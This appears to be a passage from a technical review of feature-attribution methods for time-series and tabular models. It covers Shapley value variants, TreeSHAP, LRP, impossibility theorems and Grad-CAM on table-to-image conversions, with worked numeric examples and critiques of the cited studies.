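Neighbouring readings are often so similar that several different rules work equally well, and SHAP and LIME may lead to different ones. PHAR can merge these rules, but the result is longer. Mozolewski reports in *Beyond Heatmaps* that, on 43 datasets, rules from SHAP had a median confidence of 94% and used a median of 4.5 readings. Keeping every condition from every method raised the median to 42.6 readings, too many to follow. A sparse regression that dropped redundant conditions cut the median to 6 readings, with 94% confidence and 12% coverage.

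A rule can have high confidence even if the model doesn't use the readings in it. For example, if two readings always rise together and the model uses only one, a rule about the other can have the same confidence. The rules also refer to fixed positions, so the same heartbeat a few steps later may not satisfy them.

### Named regions

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scores the parts of a signal that experts have names for. In a heartbeat recording, these are the P wave, the QRS complex (the tall spike) and the T wave, plus the background between them.

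GRAIL describes each region by a few features, such as its level, trend and peak height. To remove a feature, it draws a replacement value from a reference group (normal cases by default) and generates a new stretch of signal with this value that joins smoothly to its surroundings. It then computes Owen values, which are Shapley values for grouped features. It adds features in random order but finishes one region before starting the next, so the feature scores add up to a score for the region. An extra feature covers any detail the description misses, so the total is exact.

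In one abnormal heartbeat, the QRS complex scored 5.70 in favour of the abnormal class, and 4.16 of that came from its raised level. A cardiologist can learn more from these scores than from a red patch on a heatmap. Age and sex can have scores on the same scale. For a model that detects thickened heart muscle, age had an average absolute score of 1.66, compared with 1.43 for the QRS complex. A heatmap of the signal alone would not have shown how much the model relied on age.

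Menadjiev and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing regions and correlating their scores with the changes in the model's output. They ran the test once with regions regenerated by GRAIL's own generator and once with a cruder replacement spliced in. The table compares GRAIL with the best of twelve other methods on five of the six datasets.

| Data | Regenerated: GRAIL | Regenerated: best other | Spliced: GRAIL | Spliced: best other |
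|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| Heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| Heartbeats with age and sex | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| Engine sensor | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |
| Semiconductor sensor | 0.542 | 0.113 | −0.079 | 0.335 |

GRAIL beats every competitor when the test removes regions by GRAIL's own method, which is to regenerate them. When the test uses a different removal method, at least one competitor beats GRAIL on every dataset. Because the ranking depends on the removal method, Menadjiev and colleagues report both results. They argue that regeneration is the fairer test because the altered signals stay realistic. That is plausible for heartbeats, but their checks found that the variation in generated regions doesn't match the variation in real ones. The results support the claim that GRAIL faithfully describes how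 a model responds to GRAIL's replacements, but not that it is faithful in general. The samples were also small (20 to 100 signals per dataset), and a study with expert users is still to come.

### How the choice of units changes the explanation

Whether time or frequency is the more natural unit depends on the signal. A click, the opposite of a pure tone, occupies one moment but contains all frequencies equally. For a model that detects clicks, the time heatmap would have a single peak, while the frequency heatmap would be spread out and uninformative.

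As a compromise, wavelets use short waves for high frequencies and long ones for low frequencies, so the precision varies across the map. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) extends virtual inspection layers to two wavelet transforms and introduces XACT, which learns a mask over the cells of any such transform. On simulated telephone-keypad tones with distracting extra tones, 97% of the cells XACT scored in its top two were correct, compared with 93% for FreqRISE and 84% for LRP.

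No method performed best on every test with real recordings. For one prediction of dream (REM) sleep, explained with three transforms, all three XACT maps highlighted activity near 5 Hz about 10 seconds into the recording, but only the wavelet maps also highlighted faster activity near 27 seconds. Both patterns are known signs of REM sleep, so medical knowledge isn't enough to tell which map better reflects the model.

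Faithfulness scores don't fully settle the question either. FreqRISE scored best when Frehr and colleagues rebuilt sleep recordings from the highest-ranked cells, and the average probability of the correct sleep stage quickly reached 0.95. Yet the classifier was right only 80% of the time on complete recordings. The selected cells apparently gave stronger evidence for the correct stage than the full signal did, which is different from explaining the original prediction.

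A vocabulary of shapes has an even larger effect. When GRAIL had to find the regions in heartbeats on its own, its faithfulness under regeneration fell from 0.828 to 0.496. Named regions are therefore more useful where experts already agree on the names than for discovering a pattern nobody has named.

More meaningful units are still worth these extra choices when they match what the model detects, and a user can check this for a single prediction. In one recording of the word "six", FLEXtime highlighted high frequencies that the other methods largely missed. Brüsch and colleagues kept only those frequencies and ran the classifier again, and it still recognised the word.

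## What does a score mean for one row of a table?

A table's columns already have names, such as income, age and city, so we can score them directly instead of first choosing between time points, frequencies and shapes, as we would for a time series. But a column's score still depends on what the method compares its value with and what the method assumes about the other columns.

### A row is a signed bar chart

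A coloured row has no shapes or regions to recognise. It only shows a list of signed numbers, and a bar chart shows those more precisely. Here is an applicant to an invented loan model, with one block for every 0.5:

| Column | Value | Against the loan | For the loan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 9 | | ■■■ | +1.5 |
| Income | 30,000 euros | ■■ | | −1.0 |
| Missed payments | 0 | | ■ | +0.5 |

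The values are in years, euros and counts, but the scores are all in the units of the model's output, so a reader can compare them and add them up. This isn't true of the plain gradient, which measures output per euro or per year. If the bank records income in thousands of euros instead of euros, the gradient for income becomes 1,000 times larger, although the predictions stay the same. Multiplying the gradient by the distance from a baseline cancels this change, because that distance becomes 1,000 times smaller.

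The display should also show the values, because a blue cell for income doesn't show whether the income was high or low. The zero for missed payments has a positive score because the average applicant has missed some. An outlier, such as an income of five million, can leave every other cell almost white after normalisation.

### Compared with whom?

Suppose a model computes f = 0.0001 × income, and an applicant earns 30,000. The output is 3. The score for income depends on the baseline:

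- Against a baseline of 0, it is 0.0001 × (30,000 − 0) = +3.
- Against the mean income of 40,000, it is 0.0001 × (30,000 − 40,000) = −1.

The first score compares the applicant with someone who earns nothing, and the second with the average applicant. An applicant whom the bank has refused may prefer a comparison with successful applicants. If those successful applicants earn 50,000 on average, the score is −2.

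Data preparation can decide this without anyone noticing. Many programs standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so zero stands for the average. For this applicant, gradient×input gives +3 on the raw data but −1 on the standardised data.

The score of −1 also doesn't mean that a higher income would hurt. Every additional 10,000 raises the output by 1, whatever the baseline.

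### Categories and empty cells

One-hot columns spread the scores for a categorical feature across several cells. Suppose a model adds 2 for Paris, 1 for Rome and 0 for Oslo. Half of the applicants live in Paris, 30% in Rome and 20% in Oslo. The first row below gives the scores for an applicant from Rome, with the column means as the baseline. The second row gives the scores for a model that adds 3, 2 and 1 instead and has a constant that is 1 lower.

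| Weights | Paris column | Rome column | Oslo column | City total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | −1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −1.5 | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The two models make identical predictions because everyone lives in exactly one of the cities. The individual scores differ, so they partly reflect an arbitrary choice in how the model is written. Their total is the same in both models and is easy to interpret as the difference between what Rome adds and the average, which are 1 and 1.3 in the first model. A baseline of three zeros would give different totals for the two models, 1 and 2, and it describes an applicant who lives in none of the cities.

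Adding up the columns' scores is enough for a linear model, but with Shapley values it is better to switch the group's columns on and off together. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if income is high, the Rome column is 1 and the Paris column is 0. The applicant has a high income and lives in Rome, and the baseline is a person in Paris with a low income. The output changes only when all three columns change, so each gets ⅓ and the city's total is ⅔. If the two city columns are switched together, city and income get ½ each. Scoring the columns separately also means running the model on rows that put a person in both cities or in neither.

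Missing values cause a different problem, and *A Literature Review of Explainable Tabular Data* (2024) lists them among the challenges of tabular data. People often fill an empty cell with the column's mean. If the baseline is also the mean, the cell scores zero, as if the missing value had no effect. But people may leave the income field blank because they have no income, and a model with an extra column for "income missing" can learn this. The display should show that column's score with the income score. It should also mark the filled cell, because the cell's score refers to a value that nobody reported.

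### Two columns with the same information

Columns often carry overlapping information, as weight and body mass index do. In the simplest case, x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, but the model computes f = x₁ and never uses x₂. Both columns have a mean of 0, and both are 1 in the row to explain.

Shapley values require the model's output when only some of the columns are present, and there are two common ways to fill in the rest. **Interventional** Shapley values, also called marginal, draw the absent columns independently of the present ones. **Conditional** Shapley values, also called observational, draw them from the distribution that goes with the present values:

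interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

| Columns present | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when x₂ is present without x₁. Given x₂ = 1, the conditional version also sets x₁ to 1, while the interventional version leaves x₁ at its average of 0. Averaging over the two orders in which the columns can be added gives interventional scores of (1, 0) and conditional scores of (0.5, 0.5).

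Weaker links have a smaller effect. If both columns are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, the conditional scores are 0.7 and 0.3. The two versions agree when the columns are independent.

### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. Interventional scores are true to the model, because a column the model doesn't use always gets a score of zero. Conditional scores split the credit among columns that carry the same information, which makes them true to the data.

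They argue for interventional scores with a loan example. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the columns by score and moved up to ten of them to their means, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used interventional scores. This was bound to happen because, in a linear model, the interventional score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the column's weight and μᵢ its mean, which is exactly how much the output changes when the column moves to its mean. The experiment therefore illustrates the definition but isn't independent evidence for it. Real applicants also can't always change one column and leave the others alone.

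Conditional scores can be more useful than interventional scores to a biologist looking for genes worth testing, who cares about the disease rather than a particular model. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a group of similar ones and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by their average conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores, because conditional scores can credit genes that the lasso ignored.

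Another way to spread the credit is to change the model. Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, which tends to share weight among similar genes, so even interventional scores spread across them. If the aim is to learn about the data, this may work as well as changing the explanation.

Credit for unused columns can be useful or misleading. In a health survey of 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index got conditional credit even though it was not in the model, and the other columns' scores shrank. The same thing happens in the small example, where x₁ scores 1 alone, ½ with one copy and ⅓ with two copies, although the model hasn't changed.

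Chen and colleagues see this as useful for detecting bias when a model relies on substitutes for a sensitive column that its developers left out. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes a similar point about redlining, in which a neighbourhood stands in for race. A conditional score can give reason to suspect that a model relies on a substitute, but it can't show which column the model used.

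The weakness of interventional scores is that they require running the model on rows that don't exist. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates how some of these rows fall well outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate. For example, a second model, g = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂), gives the same output as f on every real row, because x₁ − x₂ is always zero on those rows. Its conditional scores are again (0.5, 0.5), but its interventional scores are (11, −10). The interventional scores describe the formula correctly, including behaviour that no real applicant would trigger.

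This is useful to a programmer who is debugging the model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that interventional scores can show whether a model depends on weight or on body mass index. Scores of +11 and −10 would baffle an applicant, however. Neither version is wrong, but unless a chart names the version, a reader can't tell whether a score of zero means that the model ignored the column.

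### Exact scores for tree models

Many models for tables consist of decision trees. For these, TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values by working through the leaves of each tree, without trying all 2ᵈ sets of columns. Suppose a tree outputs 0 if income is below 35,000. Otherwise, it outputs 2 if savings are below 5,000 and 6 if they are not. The applicant has an income of 50,000 and savings of 8,000, and the baseline person has an income of 30,000 and savings of 2,000.

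For each leaf, let a be the number of columns that must come from the applicant to reach it, and b the number that must come from the baseline. If the leaf's value is w, each applicant column gets w · (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!, and each baseline column gets −w · a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!.

- To reach the leaf with value 6, both columns must come from the applicant, so each gets 6 · ½ = 3.
- To reach the leaf with value 2, income must come from the applicant and savings from the baseline, so income gets 1 and savings −1.

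The scores are 4 for income and 2 for savings, which add up to the output of 6. The amount of computation grows with the number of leaves instead of doubling with each added column. For an ensemble, the program adds the scores from all the trees. If the baseline is made up of many people, it averages the scores over them.

These are interventional values. Another version of TreeSHAP uses no baseline people. When a split uses an absent column, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way, which only roughly approximates the conditional values. "Exact" therefore describes the arithmetic, and the user still has to choose between interventional and conditional scores.

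### Foundation models for tables

Conditional scores are harder to compute because they require estimating how the columns depend on each other. TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, takes a whole training table as input and predicts new rows without further training. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses TabPFN to predict the output of the model under study from only the columns in S, which gives an estimate of v(S). With eight columns there are 254 sets to estimate, and training a separate neural network for each would take too long.

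Olsen and Christensen tested this on simulated data with known Shapley values, at correlations from 0 to 0.9. At correlations of 0.5 and 0.9, TabPFN was more accurate than methods that learn to generate the missing columns. Methods that assume a normal distribution were even more accurate when the simulated data were normal, but became notably worse when the data followed a different distribution. Across the simulated and real datasets, TabPFN was usually the best method. For models with abrupt steps, it was slightly less accurate than tree-based estimators but much faster.

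One variant passes the absent columns to TabPFN as missing values. This is convenient, but a missing value in a real table can be informative, as with the blank income field, so TabPFN may not distinguish a column left out of the calculation from one left blank on the form.

*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses one model to produce both the prediction and the scores. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates Shapley values from the data and the explained model's outputs, without access to the model itself. Its raw scores may not add up correctly, so a later step adjusts them. A method that uses only the data and outputs can't always recover the interventional scores. If x₂ always equals x₁, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ have the same output on every row, so no such method can distinguish them, but their interventional scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

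### LRP on customer records

*Explaining Deep Learning Models for Structured Data using Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Ullah, Rios and colleagues, 2020) extends LRP to tables, using two public datasets. One covers 7,043 telephone customers, about 27% of whom left the company, and its 19 columns became 28 after one-hot coding. The other covers about 285,000 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. Most of its columns are anonymous mixtures of the original ones, so nobody can use domain knowledge to judge the heatmaps for this dataset.

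The model was a one-dimensional convolutional network, which slides small filters along the row. For one customer who left, the LRP heatmap highlighted a plausible set of features: a monthly contract, fibre-optic internet, high charges, old age and no phone service. Ullah and colleagues scaled the heatmaps from 0 to 1, which leaves no obvious colour for evidence against the prediction.

They report that LRP is "more effective" than LIME and SHAP, and much faster. On a laptop processor, explaining one record took 1–2 seconds with LRP, 22 with LIME and 108 with SHAP. This order is expected, because LRP needs a single backward pass and the other two rerun the model many times. The exact ratios are less informative, because the speed of LIME and SHAP depends on their settings, and SHAP took only about 60 seconds in *XPlainIT*, a demonstration of the same system by Mckeever, Ullah and Rios.

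The evidence for "more effective" is much weaker. It has two parts:

- **Agreement.** Ullah and colleagues used LRP's ranking as the reference and checked whether the other methods chose similar columns. On the customer data, all three methods shared five of their top eight. On the fraud data, LIME and SHAP chose the same eight columns. LRP's longer list of eleven included six of those and left out the other two. Agreement with LRP can't show that LRP is better, and here the two rivals agreed more with each other.
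- **Retraining.** They chose 16 of the 28 customer columns by LRP score and trained new models on those alone. The best network's accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.5%, but it also had more layers than the original. Logistic regression stayed at about 80%. Ullah and colleagues didn't train models on 16 columns chosen by SHAP, by LIME or at random, so the gain may have nothing to do with LRP.

The study also picked the columns using correctly classified test records, which may have made the later results look better. Even a fair retraining test would only show that the columns are useful for the task, not that the original network relied on them. The study therefore supports the claim that LRP works on tables and is fast, but not that its explanations are better.

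The choice of network may also make the heatmaps depend on the order of the columns in the file. Each filter combines adjacent columns and applies the same weights to every such group, whether that is age and contract or charges and gender. Ullah and colleagues hope that the filters will learn useful combinations, but the column order determines which combinations the first layer can use. A later layer connects everything, so the network can still predict well. Training it on several random column orders and comparing each column's scores would show how much the heatmaps change. Turning rows into images raises the same issue in two dimensions. LRP works just as well on an ordinary network that connects every column to every neuron, so it requires neither filters nor images.

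### What a score can't reveal about nearby changes

People often read a score as advice, for example by taking a negative score for income to mean that more income would help or hurt. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such readings can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the output minus the average baseline output. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per column, each column gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and the usual interventional form of SHAP have both properties.

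Suppose two models have income as their only input column, and both output 3 at an income of 30,000 and 4 at the baseline of 40,000. By completeness, the score is −1 in both cases. But the first model's output may rise steadily between the two incomes, while the second's falls until 32,000 and then rises. A raise of 1,000 would then help an applicant earning 30,000 under the first model and hurt them under the second.

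The theorem generalises this to any two ways the output might depend on a column near the row. For each, there is a model that behaves that way near the row, and the two models can have the same score for the column because their behaviour further away can make up the difference. When someone uses the scores to tell the two behaviours apart, the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two cases add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves.

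Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem is narrower than that:

- It concerns what happens when a column changes, not whether the score is a correct share of the difference from the baseline.
- It is about the worst case. It doesn't say how often the models that people actually train behave so awkwardly.
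- The set of possible models must be rich enough, as it is for ReLU networks. If the user knows that the model is linear, the scores reveal its weights.
- The proof assumes continuous columns, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to columns with more than a few distinct values.
- The gradient is exempt for sufficiently small changes.

The theorem also doesn't cover conditional Shapley values when columns depend on each other, because they aren't linear in this sense. The score of 0.5 for an unused column breaks the rule. They aren't a better guide to changes just because the theorem doesn't cover them.

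Bilodeau and colleagues then tested real networks on five tables, covering wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and shellfish. They changed one column at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction and presence of a sizeable effect on the network's output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better, but only sometimes.

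Part of the failure on direction may come from how the test used the scores. The test assumed that a high score means raising the column raises the output. With the mean as the baseline, this is wrong even for the linear income model, where the score is −1 although more income helps. The assumption would hold about half the time, since about half the values lie below the mean. With the column's minimum as the baseline, the sign would always be right for a linear model, and integrated gradients did generally do better with that baseline. Dividing the score by the value's difference from the baseline would be a fairer reading. The theorem allows any reading of the scores, so this problem doesn't affect it.

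Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. For images, they estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to check reliably whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels. But for a loan applicant who asks about a raise, a few runs at slightly higher incomes give the answer directly.

### New methods and a controlled benchmark

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, proposes a variant of gradient×input that filters out noise. It first computes the gradient g for every training row and averages the products of its entries into a matrix M = (1/n) Σ ggᵀ. It keeps only the main directions of this matrix, those with at least 1% of the strength of the largest, which gives M_K. The score for column j is then

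Rⱼ = |(xⱼ − meanⱼ) · (g M_K)ⱼ|

divided by the sum over all columns. The scores have no sign, so they can't form the signed bar chart that a single decision calls for.

To test it, Katakam generated tables with 20 columns, of which only five or six determined the class, and trained a network on each table. The results table shows the rank correlation with the correct scores and the share of the total score that fell on irrelevant columns. If every column had the same score, the irrelevant columns would get 70–75% of the total.

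| Method | Linear: correlation | Irrelevant share | Nonlinear: correlation | Irrelevant share | Interactions: correlation | Irrelevant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 7% | 0.52 | 24% | 0.53 | 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 16% | 0.51 | 41% | 0.47 | 50% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 17% | 0.36 | 62% | 0.23 | 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 25% | 0.40 | 45% | 0.43 | 53% |
| Gradient×input | 0.52 | 30% | 0.40 | 46% | 0.43 | 54% |

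AGOP-IxG performs best and takes at most a tenth of a second per dataset, compared with 33 seconds for SHAP. But the correct scores come from the formula that generated the data, not from the network. On the two harder tasks, the network fitted every training label, including those changed by random noise, so it had probably learned something from the irrelevant columns. A method that hides those columns then matches the formula better but may be less faithful to the network. The correct scores are also a gradient multiplied by the distance from the mean, much like AGOP-IxG's scores.

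The filter can also hide rare effects, which is a problem in fraud detection, where the unusual rows are often the ones that need explaining. Suppose column A has a gradient of 1 in all of 1,000 training rows, and column B has a gradient of 2 in one row and 0 elsewhere. If both values in that row are 1 above their means, gradient times distance gives B two thirds of the total, while AGOP-IxG gives it 0.2%.

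Katakam compared five methods on two real tables, one of incomes and one of card defaults, by replacing the columns each method ranked highest with their means and retraining the network. All five were nearly tied, and AGOP-IxG came last on incomes and third on defaults.

Other work starts from the overlap between columns. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, introduce ExCIR, which measures how consistently a column moves with the model's output. For every row, it multiplies the column's distance from its centre by the output's distance from its centre. With N as the sum of these products and D as the sum of their absolute values, the score is

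ExCIR = ½ (1 + N/D)

If the products for four rows are 3, 2, −1 and 0, then N = 4, D = 6 and the score is 0.83. A score of ½ is neutral, and lower scores mean the column and the output tend to move in opposite directions. ExCIR needs only one pass over the table and no further runs of the model. But it ranks columns over many rows, so it can't explain a single row.

ExCIR is also true to the data rather than to the model. In the example where f = x₁ and x₂ is a copy of x₁, both columns score 1, although f doesn't depend on x₂. ExCIR can also miss a column if the output doesn't steadily rise or fall with it. For f = x² with values spread evenly around zero, the products cancel and the score is ½, although x completely determines the output.

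An extension, BLOCKCIR, gives a set of related columns one joint score, so that near-duplicates don't count twice. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores fail for some very simple functions of correlated columns and that group scores can succeed. Grouping also removes the conflict between interventional and conditional Shapley values in the example. If x₁ and x₂ count as one part, that part scores 1 under both.

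## Does turning a table into an image make image heatmaps usable?

Grad-CAM needs a grid of positions, which a table row doesn't have. Some researchers supply one by giving every column a fixed pixel. Each row becomes a small image, with each column's value as its pixel's brightness. An image network learns to classify these images, Grad-CAM shows which region mattered, and a lookup turns that region back into column names.

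Ullah and colleagues used filters that combined whichever columns were adjacent in the file. Most table-to-image methods instead place columns close together if they have similar values across the training rows, so a filter covers a group of related columns.

### Two ways to place the columns

Sharma, Vans and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInsight*, project the columns onto a plane:

1. They turn the table on its side, so that each column becomes a point described by its values in all the training rows.
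2. They give each point two coordinates with t-SNE or kernel PCA, two standard methods for flattening data, which keep similar points close together.
3. They find the smallest rectangle around the points and turn it upright.
4. They divide the rectangle into pixels and assign each column to the pixel it falls in.
5. For each row, they fill the pixels with the row's values, scaled to between 0 and 1. A pixel that several columns share shows their average.

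Their largest table had 60,483 genes, but its images had only 200 × 200 = 40,000 pixels, so many genes had to share pixels. In other cases, many pixels are blank. For a table of 2,500 genes, for example, DeepInsight produced images of 87,849 pixels.

That second figure comes from Zhu, Brettin and colleagues (2021), in *Converting tabular data into images for deep learning with convolutional neural networks*. Their own method, IGTD (Image Generator for Tabular Data), gives each column exactly one pixel and normally leaves none empty:

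1. It measures the distance between every two columns and ranks the distances from smallest to largest.
2. It ranks the distances between every two pixels in the same way.
3. It puts the columns in any order and computes the error Σ |rᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ|, where rᵢⱼ is the rank for columns i and j, and qᵢⱼ is the rank for their pixels.
4. It takes the column it has gone longest without considering, finds the swap that reduces the error most, and repeats until the error stops falling.

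For example, a loan table with four columns can be turned into a 2×2 picture with one pixel per column. The pairs of columns, ranked from most to least similar, might be income and savings (1), debts and missed payments (2), income and debts (3), savings and missed payments (4), income and missed payments (5), and savings and debts (6). When the pairs of pixels are ranked from closest to farthest apart, the four adjacent pairs tie for ranks 1 to 4, so each gets the average of 2.5. The two diagonal pairs tie for ranks 5 and 6, so each gets 5.5.

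| | Start | After one swap | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Income, debts | Income, debts | Income, savings |
| Bottom row | Missed payments, savings | Savings, missed payments | Debts, missed payments |
| Error | 16 | 5 | 5 |

Swapping savings and missed payments puts the two least similar pairs on the diagonals and cuts the error from 16 to 5. The mirror image has the same distances and therefore the same error, so IGTD has no basis for choosing between the two layouts.

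A later variant, *Image generator for tabular data based on non-Euclidean metrics for CNN-based classification* (2026), replaces the usual straight-line distance between columns. Another, *LM-IGTD* (Gómez-Martínez, Lara-Abelenda and colleagues, 2024), adds noisy copies of columns when a table has too few to fill a useful picture. The heatmap can then put heat on a copy, so a column's score has to include the heat on all its copies.

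### From the heat back to the columns

Suppose a network refuses a loan only because of missed payments. If Grad-CAM had one value per pixel, only the bottom right pixel in the swapped layout would be hot, and the lookup would correctly return missed payments.

But Grad-CAM uses the network's last stack of feature maps, which is usually much coarser than the picture. Suppose this network merges each row of pixels into one cell. The lower cell has a heat of 1 and the upper cell 0, so enlarging the map to the picture's size colours both lower pixels.

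| Column | One cell per pixel | One cell per row, swapped layout | One cell per row, mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Debts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The heatmap attributes the refusal to savings in one layout and to debts in the other, although the decision depended on neither. Both sound like sensible reasons to refuse a loan, so a reader would probably not notice the mistake.

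Real networks merge far more pixels than this. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (Bhavikatti and Stamp, 2026) uses a common image network and enlarges its last grid from 7 × 7 cells to 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels. Heat that spills this far in a photograph often still lands on the same object, but in an image made from a table it lands on whatever columns the designer put there.

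Giving each column more room reduces the spill. *Tab2Visual* (Mamdouh, El-Melegy and colleagues, 2025) draws each column as a bar in its own rectangle, with the bar's width showing the value. In a 224-pixel-wide image, nine columns arranged 3 × 3 would each get a rectangle about 75 pixels wide, compared with 32 pixels for a Grad-CAM cell. This layout doesn't work for thousands of columns.

DeepInsight also loses information when several columns share a pixel. It averages them, so no heatmap of the picture can show which of them mattered. *DeepInsight-3D architecture for anti-cancer drug response prediction with deep-learning on multi-omics* (2023) stacks three kinds of measurement as the three colour layers of one picture. An activation map has only one value per position, so it can show which gene mattered but not which kind of measurement.

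### VG-TIE

The method *VG-TIE* (Chushig-Muzo, López-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) fixes the positions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions in which the rows of a table vary. A column's loadings are its weights in these directions.

1. VG-TIE standardises each column, so that 0 is the average.
2. It uses the column's loadings as coordinates in a 64 × 64 picture. If two columns land on the same pixel, it shifts them by one pixel.
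3. It draws each value as a circle, green if it is above average and red if it is below. The circle is larger and brighter the further the value is from the average, and an average value stays black.
4. It lines up the columns by the size of their first loading and draws a blue line between two columns if every value between them in the line is lower than both. This is a horizontal visibility graph. A second version of VG-TIE uses a looser rule that produces more lines.

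After training an image network, VG-TIE computes a score for each column:

score = Grad-CAM heat at the column's pixel × brightness of that pixel

Brightness is the average of the three colour channels. A green value of 0.9 with no red or blue gives a brightness of 0.3, so with a heat of 0.8 the score is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

The multiplication removes some of the spilled heat, because a neighbouring column with an average value is black and scores zero. But a neighbour with an unusual value still gets a score, whether or not the network used it. A blue line between two other columns can also brighten a pixel it crosses. Like Grad-CAM, the scores can't show evidence against the prediction.

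Chushig-Muzo and colleagues compared the accuracy of VG-TIE with that of 11 other table-to-image methods and variants on six datasets. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The VG-TIE column shows results for the horizontal graph.

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | VG-TIE | Best competitor | IGTD | DeepInsight with t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
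| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Parkinson's disease | 195 | 22 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Breast tumours | 569 | 30 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Biodegradable chemicals | 1,055 | 41 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 57 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Musk molecules | 476 | 168 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.71 |

VG-TIE matches the best competing method on most of the six datasets and beats it on the musk molecules. On four of the datasets, the best competitor stacks a bar chart, a matrix of differences between values and a copy of the raw numbers. On the breast tumours it uses only the bar chart, and on the biodegradable chemicals it uses only the matrix. None of these methods places similar columns together, so that placement doesn't seem to be what makes these networks accurate.

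The figures for IGTD and DeepInsight are hard to trust, since three of them are worse than guessing. *TabSOM* (Chushig-Muzo, Rodríguez de Cara and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an overlapping team, reports 0.86 for IGTD on the Parkinson's data instead of 0.54. The VG-TIE comparison also includes no model trained on the original tables, so it can't show whether converting them to images is worthwhile.

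To check the importance rankings, the VG-TIE study averaged the scores over all rows of the diabetes and breast tumour data. It compared the result with rankings from two tree models, random forest and XGBoost, and with a ranking based on the number of lines at each column. All the rankings put glucose first for diabetes and ranked size measurements high for tumours, but they agreed less on lower-ranked columns. The number of pregnancies ranked high when the study compared Grad-CAM scores between the two classes, but low in the tree models.

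This is weak evidence of faithfulness. The tree models may rely on different columns than the network does, and glucose is such an obvious sign of diabetes that almost any reasonable method should find it. The number of lines depends only on the pictures, so it doesn't explain the network. A deletion test on the columns would have been more informative.

### The case for gene expression

The idea is most convincing for gene expression, where a table can have thousands of columns, many of which rise and fall together. On data from ten types of cancer, DeepInsight classified 99% of the test samples correctly, compared with 96% for a random forest. For predicting how cancer cells respond to drugs, networks trained on IGTD pictures explained 85.6% of the variance on one dataset and 74.0% on another, compared with 83.4% and 73.4% for the best model trained on the original tables. Zhu and colleagues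 caution that if a table's columns are independent, there are no relationships for a picture to show.

Supporters can also argue that spilled heat does less harm here. Genes often act in groups, so a biologist may care more about a group of related genes than about the single gene a network happened to use. This reasoning resembles the argument for conditional Shapley values.

In *DeepFeature*, Sharma, Lysenko and colleagues (2021) marked the hot region in each sample's picture, merged the regions for each type of cancer and listed every gene in the merged regions. For all ten types of cancer, the lists from their best layout matched more known cancer-related gene sets than lists from logistic regression did.

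But the layout may account for part of that success. It puts genes with similar activity next to each other, and such genes often belong to the same pathway. Even a random region might therefore match known pathways better than a list of scattered genes. Comparing the hot regions with random regions of the same size would show how much the heatmap adds beyond the layout.

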